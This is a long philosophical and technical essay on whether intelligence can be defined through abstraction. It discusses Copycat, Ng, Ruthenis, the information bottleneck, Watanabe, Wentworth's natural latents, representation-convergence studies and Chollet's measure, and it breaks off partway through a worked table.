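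Ned Block, who imagined the machine that looks up its replies in a table, argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and yet, because of their internal processing, only one might be intelligent. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, contends that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner workings, shows that it isn't intelligent. If that is right, a careful enough observer could decide which systems are intelligent without a process definition. Ngo's reason for wanting one would still hold, because he wanted an explanation and did not need the definition to change any verdicts about which systems are intelligent.

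There may also be no single process behind intelligence, as Legg and Hutter suspected. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) calls the idea of intelligence as a unified capacity "conceptually unstable". Anyone who defines intelligence by abstraction has to show that abstraction is a single process and that people can recognise it in a machine unlike themselves.

### Letter strings and bridges

Mitchell describes conceptual abstraction as extending a concept to new situations, including ones far removed from anything we can see. Her example is "bridge". People who know about bridges over rivers easily understand a bridge made of ants, the bridge of a song, or bridging the gender gap, and can even say what is on each side of that gap. A vision program that correctly labels a photograph of the Golden Gate may be unable to do any of this. People extend concepts by analogy, mapping the essence of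 one situation onto another. Hofstadter even defines a concept as "a package of analogies".

(Not everything that goes by the name of abstraction is like this. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) separates conceptual abstraction, which it considers central to science and mathematics, from a more perceptual kind, and places puzzles like Raven's nearer to the perceptual kind.)

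Bridges involve a lot of background knowledge, so Hofstadter devised a miniature world in which the only objects are letters. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, works through several of its problems. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people see the first change as replacing the rightmost letter with its successor in the alphabet and answer ijl. Other rules fit equally well. "Replace the rightmost letter with d" gives ijd, and "replace every c with d" leaves ijk as it was.

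Now suppose the string to change is xyz. The rule that worked for ijk can't be applied, because z has no successor and the alphabet in this puzzle doesn't start again at a. Some people adjust the rule and answer xyd or xyy. Others notice that abc is at the beginning of the alphabet and xyz is at the end, so the two strings mirror each other, with a corresponding to z and c to x. The original change moved c one step further from the beginning of the alphabet, so x should move one step further from the end. That gives wyz, which many people find the most satisfying answer even if they didn't think of it. This problem is harder because the solver has to swap three concepts for their opposites at once: first letter for last letter, rightmost for leftmost, and successor for predecessor.

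Hofstadter and Mitchell wrote a program called Copycat to model how people do this. It has a network of concepts, such as "successor" and "group", and a workspace where many small routines propose ways to group and match the letters. At first the routines work largely at random. As the groupings and matches begin to fit together, the program lowers a quantity called temperature, which makes the routines less random, and it settles on an interpretation. They supplied all the concepts by hand, and Mitchell acknowledges that the program could adapt these concepts to new situations but could not learn new concepts.

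Mitchell defines analogy-making as perceiving different things as the "same" at some abstract level, but doesn't say what makes a level abstract or two things the same on it. Her later survey explains abstraction in terms of analogy, so defining either one this way is circular. She admitted that she might not be able to convince someone who really believed that ijd was a better answer than ijl, and joked that people like that would have been eaten by tigers in the Pleistocene. Her point was that evolution has given people a shared sense of which level of abstraction is appropriate. That is a reasonable standard for Copycat, which was a model of human thought, but using it in a definition of machine intelligence would make human agreement the criterion.

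In 2021 Mitchell thought that no AI system was anywhere close to forming humanlike abstractions. Models have since become very good at her letter-string problems. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) found in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99% of a set of problems in a scrambled alphabet. They noted that accuracy alone doesn't show what reasoning produced the answers.

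### Ng's definition by similarity

Ng thought that Legg and Hutter's definition suited agents that pursue rewards, but not a program that generates pictures, which has no obvious environment or goal. He wanted a definition that covered both and did not depend on human judgement. Informally, he defines intelligence as the ability to generate more examples of a concept when given some examples of it. Shown a horse as an example of a means of transport, an intelligent system might come up with a car.

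The formal version measures how easily someone could tell the new examples from the old ones:

Δ = sup |σ({f(x) : x in S}) − σ({f(x′) : x′ in Ŝ})|, taken over every f in F

- S is the collection of examples given to the system, and Ŝ is the collection that it generates.
- F is a family of distinguishers. Each distinguisher f gives any item a number between 0 and 1, as a judge or an automated critic might.
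- σ is a scoring rule that turns a whole collection of such numbers into one number. It could be the average.
- "sup" (supremum) picks out the largest gap that any distinguisher finds, so the most discerning one settles the matter.

A system is ε-intelligent with respect to a concept if Δ is no greater than the tolerance ε. Suppose S is a set of film stills in the style of the animation company Studio Ghibli, and two critics rate how authentic each picture looks. The first critic gives the originals an average of 0.90 and the computer's imitations 0.85. The second, who is more discerning, gives the originals 0.95 and the imitations 0.70. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.25, and Δ is the larger of the two, 0.25. The program is therefore ε-intelligent with respect to this concept at a tolerance of 0.3 but not at 0.1.

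The definition depends on the word "similar" ("same" in the informal version). Ng calls two collections similar if no distinguisher in F can separate them by more than ε, so what counts as similar depends on which distinguishers F contains. Any scribble will pass if F contains only critics who give everything 0.5, but if F contains every possible critic, one of them will find some difference between a new picture and the old ones. Ng says that practical fitness governs the choice of concepts, since people pay attention to those that meet their needs, and that a distinguisher has to be more precise than the tolerance it tests. These are sensible rules for setting up an evaluation, but they don't determine which features of a picture matter. Ng also writes that identifying a suitable concept "is itself an act of intelligence", so the tester needs some intelligence before the measurement begins.

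Another weakness is that a photocopier making exact copies counts as perfectly intelligent with respect to every concept that anyone can illustrate on paper. Every distinguisher gives each copy the same number as its original, so Δ is 0 whatever F and σ are. Adding stricter critics doesn't help, since even a critic who had memorised the originals would accept the copies, and would reject a new picture. Ng deliberately allows for memorisation, doesn't require a system to learn, and even counts a species that reproduces itself as a valid expression of intelligence. To exclude the photocopier, the definition would have to require the generated items to be new, and the formula has no term for novelty.

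### Ruthenis on new abstractions

Ruthenis defines general intelligence as the capacity to construct and understand arbitrary mathematical objects and to use them in solving problems. He observes that people do this when they cope with complicated systems by turning them into simpler objects, such as a series of chess moves into a strategy or a mass of traders into a market. The newness of these objects is central to his account. Each follows its own rules, as a ball behaves quite differently from the particles it is made of, yet people manage to learn these rules at one level after another.

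Ruthenis later split the capacity in two. A system needs a way to construct any abstract object and a planning method that can accept whatever object it has just constructed. His example is a person who has forgotten noughts and crosses, hears the rules again, and has an hour to think before playing against a machine that moves at random. She would soon work out that the centre square is valuable, without losing any games first. He thinks a system with general intelligence can build one abstraction on top of another without outside correction, while a system without it could not use a new concept like this until trial and error, or further training, had adjusted its behaviour.

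Ruthenis believes that this ability is all or nothing, and he compares it to Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. Running a system faster doesn't make it Turing-complete, even if it falls just short. Minds with general intelligence may still differ in memory, speed and skill. Ruthenis also considers general intelligence inseparable from pursuing goals of some kind, because building abstractions implies something to use them for. The goals can be anything.

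Ruthenis judged that, by this standard, the large language models of 2023 had no general intelligence. A model that has read "vulpnftj = −1" can work out that 3 + vulpnftj is 2, although it has probably never seen that variable. Ruthenis's explanation was that the model fills in a blank in a template it acquired during training. He thought the models did everything this way, using a huge but fixed stock of templates, some of them very abstract. In *A Bear Case* (2025), he still expected that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI.

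All of this depends on the word "new", which Ruthenis never defines. Noughts and crosses is new only to the person who has forgotten it. His standard is stricter when he denies that language models produce anything new, because he means that their ideas are combinations or variations of what people have already thought. Applying that standard requires knowing how much a combination must differ from existing ideas to count as a new abstraction, which Ruthenis grants nobody can measure. He also allows that a large enough stock of templates might in the limit amount to general intelligence, though he thinks this would be an extremely inefficient way to achieve it. To judge the models, he relied partly on what he called a "vague felt-sense" that their ideas were stale, which comes close to Justice Stewart's position.

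"Without outside correction" is also less clear than it looks. One commenter pointed out that Ruthenis's definition seems to cover gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network during training, since it can learn new mathematical structures in a wide range of fields. Ruthenis could reply that gradient descent needs constant error signals from outside. But physicists also need experiments to find their mistakes, and he certainly means to include physicists.

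### Does there have to be a threshold?

In the comments under *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, cfoster0 doubted that there was any all-or-nothing property left to find, because people had once thought that logic, strategic games, language and art each required some core of general intelligence, and engineers had then managed them piece by piece. cfoster0 asked what Ruthenis would expect to see if no sharp threshold existed. He answered that animals would vary more in their abilities and that people would find much of the world impossible to understand. An octopus, for example, might regularly succeed through plans that no human could follow. Since people can apparently make sense of any animal's behaviour, he concluded that human intelligence is fully general. cfoster0 replied that animals and the universe had been very hard to understand at first, and people had worked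 them out gradually.

cfoster0 also turned the comparison with Turing-completeness against Ruthenis. Extremely simple systems are Turing-complete, including one that does nothing but update a row of black and white cells by a fixed rule. If general intelligence has a threshold like that, the neural networks of 1995 might already have crossed it, and everything interesting would lie in what came afterwards. Ruthenis agreed that the threshold for computation is low, but said that general intelligence also needs a large stock of concepts to work on. Otherwise, programmers would have managed to write it by hand last century.

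This left them disagreeing about what separates people from other animals. cfoster0 thought language and culture were enough to explain the difference, because they let people accumulate better concepts over generations. Ruthenis thought no species could have language and culture without first having the all-or-nothing ability. Both explanations fit the fact that only humans do physics, so it doesn't show which is right. Ruthenis eventually suggested that they would get no further without mathematical frameworks and experiments.

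Another commenter found it strange to give GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, a zero for general intelligence. This commenter suggested an analogy with the geometric series a + ar + ar² + …, which adds up to a/(1 − r) when r is between 0 and 1. The total is 2a when r is 0.5 and 10a when r is 0.9, but it becomes infinite when r reaches 1. If r stood for the number of further useful ideas that each idea leads to, a system could have some intelligence from the start, improve steadily for a long time and then take off. A third commenter accepted that universality might be all or nothing, but expected systems to reach it through continuous improvement, without a sudden jump in ability. This commenter also conceded that there is a threshold at which a system "can meaningfully build and chain novel abstractions". That threshold depends on what "meaningfully" means. A program that strings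 random definitions together produces endless new mathematical objects, and nobody would call it generally intelligent, but neither side said what would make its objects meaningful.

*general intelligence is not that definite*, an essay from a series of notes on thinking, objects to any such line. It argues that even the capacity to take in new structures for thinking, a suggested threshold for general intelligence, is "a rich developing thing" with no principled place to draw the line. Its short answer to how thinking works is that "one finds good components for thinking, and puts them to use", though it acknowledges in a footnote that this would be circular as a definition.

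Ruthenis described a test for general intelligence but didn't trust it. Someone could train an AI on everything people knew up to a certain date, then see whether it could make the discoveries people made over the following years. If the period is short, most of the necessary ideas may already be in the training data. A discovery might only require combining a fact from physics with one from biology. A model that had read everything could do that directly, whereas a biologist who knew no physics might have to reinvent the physics. If the period is long, say from 1940 to 2020, combining known ideas surely wouldn't be enough, but most people would fail too, and he counts nearly all people as generally intelligent. Only an AI of genius would pass, and he thought such an AI would be too dangerous to test.

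Some period in between should avoid both problems, but Ruthenis did not know how to find it. The other commenter suggested removing a whole field, such as complexity theory, from the training data and giving the AI the problems that led people to invent it. This is more practical, because it replaces an arbitrary date with a subject whose history is well known. But the tester still has to decide whether inventing complexity theory takes a new abstraction or a clever combination of old ones, and Ruthenis's definition gives no way to tell.

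## Can abstraction be defined without a judge or a purpose?

Neither Ruthenis nor his commenters could explain what separates a meaningful abstraction from a random definition, a difficulty faced by everyone who defines intelligence by abstraction. An abstraction drops what doesn't matter, so a definition of it has to specify what matters, and to whom or for what. A street map leaves out the trees, while a forester's map of the same ground may leave out most of the streets, and neither is wrong. If what matters is whatever an intelligent being would pick out, the definition of intelligence is circular. If what matters is whatever the observer cares about, the observer decides who is intelligent. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proposed several definitions that might avoid both problems.

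### Shorter descriptions

One proposal, based on the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, defines an abstraction as a shorter description. This definition isn't circular, because comparing two lengths doesn't require a view about intelligence or importance. But by this definition, a zip program also produces abstractions. It replaces repeated strings of characters with pointers to their first occurrence, which shortens almost any text, yet hardly anyone would say that the program has grasped an idea.

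The usual reply is that tricks like this achieve only limited compression, and that compressing really well requires understanding. Marcus Hutter, one of the two inventors of universal intelligence, has backed this idea with prize money for anyone who beats the record for compressing a one-gigabyte extract from Wikipedia. A good predictor makes a good compressor, because a program that gives the next word a probability of p needs only log₂(1/p) bits to record that word when it comes next. Suppose an article says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. A program that has only counted words might give "Paris" a probability of one in a thousand and need about 10 bits to record it. A program that has stored facts about famous buildings might give it a probability of 0.99 and need about 0.015 bits. Over a whole encyclopedia, savings like this depend on knowledge of grammar, geography, arithmetic and everything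 else the articles cover.

This is a good argument about what the best compressors need, but as a definition it has no cut-off, because "really well" doesn't specify how well. A more basic problem is that dropping information is half of abstraction, and this kind of compressor drops none, because a zip file has to restore every character.

One remedy, which goes back to Kolmogorov, is to split the shortest description into a part for the regularities and a part for the random details. If a bent coin lands heads 700 times in a thousand tosses, recording the number of heads takes about 10 bits, and recording which tosses they were takes about 876 more. Together that is less than the 1,000 bits needed to record each toss separately, so recording the count saves space. The count is the abstraction, and the other 876 bits are noise that anyone can drop without judging what matters.

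But noise in this sense can matter a great deal. A telephone number is close to a random string of digits, so this method would treat it as noise, although it is the only part of a business card that a caller needs. In a photograph of a face against striped wallpaper, the stripes, not the face, are the most regular part of the picture. Engineers who design music compression choose what to discard by studying which sounds human listeners fail to notice, so an MP3 file presumably lacks some sounds that an animal with different hearing, such as a bat, would notice.

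### The information bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek tackled this problem in *The Information Bottleneck Method* (1999) by writing the thing that matters into the formula. The best summary, in their view, is the one that minimises:

I(X;T) − β × I(T;Y)

- X is what the system observes.
- T is the summary that it keeps.
- Y is the thing worth predicting.
- I is mutual information, the average number of bits that knowing one thing reveals about another. I(X;T) is therefore how much the summary retains of the original, and I(T;Y) is how much it reveals about Y.
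- β is the exchange rate, which determines how many bits of storage a bit of useful information is worth.

Suppose that a wood has four equally common kinds of mushroom, with red or brown caps, growing on logs or on the ground. The red ones are poisonous and the brown ones are safe. A cook wants to know which mushrooms are poisonous, and an ecologist wants to know which ones grow on logs. With β set to 3, the formula gives these results, where lower is better:

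| What the summary keeps | Bits kept | Result for the cook | Result for the ecologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap colour and place | 2 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Cap colour only | 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Place only | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cook should keep the colour and the ecologist should keep the place. Any two people who use the same Y and β will get the same answer, and neither needs an opinion about intelligence. But the formula does not specify Y, so someone has to choose it according to what they want to know. Tishby and his co-authors acknowledged this, and gave the names of the people in photographs and the words in recorded speech as examples of Y. Someone also has to choose β, and if it is below 1 in the mushroom example, the best summary keeps nothing.

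An obvious way to remove the chooser is to let Y be everything the system will observe later. The summary should then keep whatever helps to predict any of those observations. That includes the pattern on the wallpaper, which will be the same tomorrow, so the summary leaves out very little. Y also depends on the system's senses. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one, so only the first has any use for a concept of blue.

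### Rooms and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a state is everything about an agent's situation that affects what happens next, and a state abstraction sorts states into groups that the agent treats alike. Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared five kinds in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (2006). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent's surroundings.) Under the strictest kind, two states can share a group only if each action has the same expected reward in both states and the same chance of leading to each group.

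Imagine a robot in a room with red or blue walls and a door on the left or the right. The robot moves left or right, and after each move an experimenter puts it in one of the four possible rooms at random. In the door game it earns a point for moving towards the door. In the colour game it earns a point for moving left in a red room or right in a blue one.

| Room | Door game: reward for left, right | Colour game: reward for left, right |
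|---|---|---|
| Red, door on the left | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Red, door on the right | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Blue, door on the left | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Blue, door on the right | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In the door game, the correct abstraction groups the rooms by door position and ignores the walls. In the colour game, it groups them by colour and ignores the door. The rooms, the robot's senses and its possible actions are the same in both games, and only the reward is different.

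Removing the reward from the definition doesn't produce a neutral abstraction. The robot could then put all four rooms into one group, because nothing in the definition would rule that out. If it instead had to preserve everything it can see, it would need a separate group for each room.

Even a fixed reward doesn't determine which kind of abstraction to use. Suppose the door game gives two points in red rooms and one in blue rooms. The coarsest of the five kinds groups states that have the same best action, so it still ignores colour. The strictest kind has to keep colour, because the rewards differ. A robot can use the coarsest kind to choose its actions, but not to predict its rewards.

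*Abstractions are not Natural* makes the same point with a larger example. A system moves a cursor around a board of 36 squares and can turn each square black or white. One version of the system earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and the other for making the rim white and the middle black. If both have to use short programs, the essay predicts, the first will develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second will develop "rim" and "middle". The reward would therefore largely determine which concepts the system develops. If the programs didn't have to be short, either version could get a perfect score without abstraction, by following a list of what to do at each of the 36 squares.

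### The ugly duckling

Abstraction can't be defined simply as grouping similar things. The physicist Satosi Watanabe's *Knowing and Guessing* (1969) proves that if every property counts equally, any two different things are as similar as any other two. Watanabe named the theorem after the ugly duckling in Hans Christian Andersen's story, because under that condition two swans are no more alike than a swan and a duckling. The theorem answers the objection that these examples are rigged because four tidy rooms give no reason to prefer colour to doors, whereas in real life some things are just more alike than others.

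Suppose, for example, that birds differ only in being white or grey and large or small, which makes four kinds. A predicate is anything that is true or false of each kind, including clumsy ones like "white or small", so we can define each predicate by listing the kinds it is true of. With two options for each of the four kinds, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 predicates, including one true of every bird and one true of none.

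Any two kinds share exactly four predicates. A predicate true of both must include those two kinds, but it can include or leave out each of the other two, which gives 2 × 2 = 4.

| Pair of birds | Predicates true of both |
|---|---|
| Large white, small white | White; white or large; white or small; any bird |
| Large white, small grey | Large white or small grey; white or small; grey or large; any bird |

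A large white bird and a small grey one have no obvious feature in common, but they share exactly as many predicates as two white birds do.

We can't rule out properties like "white or small" by counting only basic features, because the facts about the birds don't determine which features are basic. Call a bird "matched" if it is either large and white or small and grey. Someone who starts with "white" and "matched" can define a large bird as one that is either white and matched or grey and unmatched. This definition is no more complicated than that of "matched". For this person, a large white bird and a small grey one share a basic feature, since both are matched, while a large white bird and a large grey one share none. Universal intelligence had the same problem with its reference machine, where a change of language could reverse the ranking of two agents.

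Similarity therefore needs a weighting of features, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that people supply it. He held that calling two things similar is empty until somebody names the respect in which they are similar. In his example, which bags at an airport are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when. A spectator may notice their shape and colour, but the pilot cares about their weight, and the passengers care about where they are going and who owns them.

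This matters for the proposals that start from analogy. Ng acknowledges that one set of examples may fit several concepts, so the right match for a horse could be a car or a zebra. Mitchell describes a program that solved 56 of the 60 problems in a standard set of Raven's matrices. People had first divided the test's pictures into objects, and the programmers had listed the attributes and relations for the program to look for, so people had already done much of the weighting of features.

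### Does the world do the choosing?

Under Watanabe's theorem, all sixteen predicates are equally good. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), thinks that the physical world makes some summaries far more useful than others, whoever is using them. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. A mouse running from a cat has to track the cat's position and direction, but it can ignore the cat's individual hairs, because their effects fade into noise before they reach the mouse. The effects of most details fade in the same way. If only a small amount of information about a thing still matters at a distance, very different minds should end up keeping the same information.

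*Natural Abstractions*, a review of this work by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, separates two claims that people often conflate. The first is that many different minds learn similar abstractions. The second is that these abstractions consist of redundant information, which can be recovered from many separate parts of a system. A rotating gear's speed is redundant because any small patch of the gear reveals it, whereas the velocity of a single atom can't be worked out from a patch on the other side.

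Wentworth's telephone theorem describes which information survives at a distance. Suppose people pass a yes-or-no message down a line and each of them gets it wrong one time in ten. After ten steps the message is right only about 55% of the time, and after twenty it is hardly better than a guess. Information about the start of any such chain can't increase or fall below zero, so the losses must eventually approach zero. In the limit, whatever information remains passes from link to link intact. In a sealed and insulated box of gas, information about the particles' exact positions soon becomes useless, like the message, while the number of particles and their total energy stay the same.

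Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, went on to ask when one mind can be sure that its concepts will translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables, or latents. The parts could be two separate chunks of a gas that has settled to an even temperature. Alice's latent is the temperature, which meets two conditions:

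- **Mediation:** once Alice knows the temperature, the details of one chunk tell her nothing more about the details of the other.
- **Redundancy:** Alice can work out the temperature from either chunk alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent. They assume that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, whatever else it may be. Bob's latent must then account for all the information that the two chunks share. The temperature can be worked out from either chunk, so Bob's latent must determine it too. Alice therefore knows that his concept contains hers, even if she has no idea how he thinks.

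They also proved the converse, that only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob might use the complete state of either chunk as his latent, since that trivially satisfies mediation. To be safe whichever chunk he picks, Alice needs a latent she can compute from either chunk alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real cases meet the theorems' conditions only approximately, and the theorems allow for this. In one example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias a thousand times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same again. The two results nearly always agree. On average, the second batch of tosses leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

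These conditions don't refer to a reward, a human being or intelligence. Someone could define abstraction as finding natural latents, and independent researchers could check one another's calculations. This is the best answer to Goodman so far, because the gas itself determines the respect in which two chunks of it are similar.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems prove much less than the hypothesis claims. Natural latents don't always exist, and Alice and Bob have to agree beforehand on how to divide the world into parts. Jenner and colleagues show why the division matters with an example of two particles that are always on the same side of a fixed point. Locating either particle reveals which side they are both on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could just as well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre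 of mass then reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant. As with the "matched" birds, the verdict depends on which variables are treated as basic, even though the facts are the same.

The example of a gear shows two further problems. First, the gear's speed and temperature are both redundant, but so is any mixture of them, such as the speed plus twice the temperature. Jenner and colleagues point out that the theorems don't single out the quantities people use. Second, the gear's speed has a detectable effect a few feet away but none in another galaxy, so somebody still has to decide what distance to use.

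Jenner and colleagues also found no theorem showing that different minds will use these abstractions. Wentworth and Lorell later gave an intuitive reason to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for everything two parts of the world reveal about each other, so a system with limited capacity has an incentive to use it.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds converge mainly because they have similar senses, surroundings, limitations and goals. Wentworth replied in the comments that a lack of convergence between systems with different goals would count against his hypothesis, but only if the goals call for general-purpose ability and the systems achieve it. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but they found both concepts useful as they became more capable. He also granted that a system could manage without natural abstractions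 by simulating every particle, though this would take an enormous amount of computing.

This is a reasonable reply to the board game example, since the game's players need no general ability, but it could become circular. Suppose a very successful machine used none of the expected abstractions. If Wentworth's supporters could dismiss it as not general enough just because it lacked those abstractions, no machine could ever refute the hypothesis. They would need a separate measure of general ability, and the obvious candidate is Legg and Hutter's, which depends on rewards.

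### Do different networks form the same abstractions?

Wentworth regards the hypothesis as something to test. He and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they couldn't do unless they had already picked out most of the things a word might plausibly mean. But all babies have human brains, so better evidence would come from different kinds of minds.

Neural networks turn each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, and researchers can check whether different networks place the same items close together. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones were more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in the vision model matched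 its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, although most of these models had learned from only pictures or only text. Huh and colleagues suggested that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Several groups have challenged this evidence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can look more alike by chance. Representing items with longer lists of numbers raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and networks with more layers give researchers more pairs of layers in which to find a good match. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairings of pictures and captions to measure the similarity expected by chance, then corrected the scores for it. The apparent convergence in overall arrangement largely disappeared,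 but the networks still tended to place the same items near each other. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise separates agreement about which items are related from agreement about the distances between them.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) objected that even the agreement about neighbours was coarse. The original test used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. A collection that small may contain only two cars, so each is the other's nearest neighbour in both models. In a large collection, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million items, the overlap between the vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs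 of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues concluded that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the finer details differently.

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) partly defended the original hypothesis. They attributed at least some of the fall in overlap to the test becoming stricter, since the ten nearest neighbours are closer in a bigger collection. Koepke and colleagues acknowledge that the test is stricter, but answer that identical representations would agree at every scale. Shi and colleagues also found that Gröger's correction can remove a real trend when applied to the best match over many layers. In one family of language models, it turned a rising trend into a falling one.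 They consider overall convergence an open question.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the similarity. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random, untrained weights scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. Some of the resemblance between language models must therefore come from their shared design. Shared design explains less of the resemblance between vision and language models, since pictures and sentences have nothing in common on the surface. But people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so that resemblance could reflect what interests people. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

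Goodman would have recognised much of this dispute. Shi and colleagues argue that the studies conflict largely because their standards differ in strictness, so the same pair of networks can pass one test and fail another. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the convergence claim until its supporters specify what they are comparing and what counts as equivalent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests that a stronger version of the claim may have to refer to how a network uses its representations in particular tasks, which would bring purposes back in. So far the evidence supports a modest version of Wentworth's hypothesis, in which networks trained on human data learn similar broad categories, but it doesn't yet show that the world alone determines those categories.

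### Where relevance could come from

A definition of abstraction still needs a source for its standard of relevance. Depending on the source, the bank's coin sorter may or may not count as capable of abstraction, though hardly anyone would call it intelligent.

If any compression counts as abstraction, the coin sorter abstracts, because it reduces each coin to one of a few sizes. A zip program and a kitchen thermometer would also qualify. Independent observers would agree about every case, but the definition would exclude almost nothing.

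If an abstraction has to be useful for a goal, then whether something counts as one depends on the goal. A coin sorter keeps exactly the information a bank needs, but it ignores the date, which is all that matters to a collector looking for rare ones. Strangers who know the goal can still agree on whether something qualifies. But a definition of intelligence based on abstraction then has to include a goal, which some of its supporters had hoped to avoid.

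A human judge could decide what is relevant instead. That suits a model of human thought like Copycat, but a machine with better concepts than ours might fail. The judge would also, like Justice Stewart, be relying on "I know it when I see it" rather than a definition.

The remaining option is to define abstraction by structure in the world, and by this standard even a coin sorter's abstraction is as natural as temperature. A coin's diameter, weight and design each reveal its denomination, and once the denomination is known, they reveal almost nothing more about one another. Denomination is therefore roughly a natural latent, and the sorter responds to it. But the engineers, not the sorter, noticed that size goes with value, and they will have to add a slot if the mint issues a new coin.

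## Is Chollet's measure of intelligence circular?

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a measure of intelligence that accounts for what engineers have already worked out for a machine, as they did for the coin sorter. *On the Measure of Intelligence* presents both the measure and a collection of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now ARC-AGI). The puzzles are better known than the measure, and readers can easily mistake a score on them for a value of his formula.

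### Why skill isn't enough

Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill because developers can raise a system's skill at a particular task as far as they like. *ARC-AGI Series*, a statement from ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded to run the tests, says that enough prior knowledge or enough training data will produce any level of skill at a task. That skill doesn't show how the system would cope with a different task. Suppose that two people get the same mark in a French exam, one after a term of evening classes and the other after a childhood in Lyon. The mark is a fair measure of their French, but it doesn't show which of them is better at learning languages.

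*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) summarises Chollet's argument that people confuse two ideas of intelligence. Darwin and Minsky held that intelligence is a collection of skills, while Turing and McCarthy held that it is the ability to create new skills. Chollet thinks this confusion explains why people stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. A chess program has a skill, but its programmers did much of the work of creating that skill.

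Chollet took the second view. The psychologist H. Woodrow gave an older version of it, calling intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity" (quoted in *On the universal definition of intelligence*). The second "capacity" can be any particular skill, such as speaking French, which an examiner can test for without having an opinion about intelligence, so repeating the word doesn't make the definition circular.

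### The formula

In words, Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The efficiency depends on three things: what the system knew beforehand (its priors), what it learned from training (its experience), and how far the task goes beyond the training (its generalisation difficulty). As a formula:

I = the average, over every task T in the scope, of w(T) × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E), with the sum taken over possible courses of training C

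The three quantities in the fraction are description lengths, measured with Kolmogorov complexity, K, and its conditional version. The conditional version, K(S | X), is the length of the shortest program that outputs S when it can consult X. If S is a recipe and X is a cookbook that contains it, K(S | X) is little more than the length of a page number.

- S is the shortest program that does the task well enough, where someone has decided what level of skill is enough.
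- R is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples.
- A is the system as it is before training.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is K(S | R, A) / K(S). It is the share of the solution that is still missing for someone who has both R and A.
- P, the priors, is (K(S) − K(S | A)) / K(S), the share of the solution that the system already contains.
- E, the experience, is the share that training supplies. At each step, the new data shortens the description of S for the system as it then is. E is the sum of these savings divided by K(S).
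- p(C) is the probability of a course of training. Courses that leave the system short of the required skill add nothing to the sum.
- w(T) is the value of doing the task well enough.

Suppose a machine has to learn to sort coins by denomination from a training tray that holds only small copper coins and large silver ones. Sorting by colour or by size would work on the tray, but assume that colour gives the shorter program. At the bank, the machine must also sort small silver coins and large copper ones, and only size works there. If the size program is 100 bits long, and a programmer who already had the colour program would need another 60 bits to write it, the generalisation difficulty is 0.6. If the tray had included a few small silver coins, sorting by colour would have failed during training. The size program would then have been the shortest one that worked, and the difficulty would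 have been close to 0.

Suppose two machines both learn to sort well enough, and neither starts with anything that helps with those 60 bits. A third machine, an ordinary coin sorter, is built with the complete solution. To keep the arithmetic simple, the task has a value of 1 and the tray is the only possible training.

| Machine | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First learner | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.0 |
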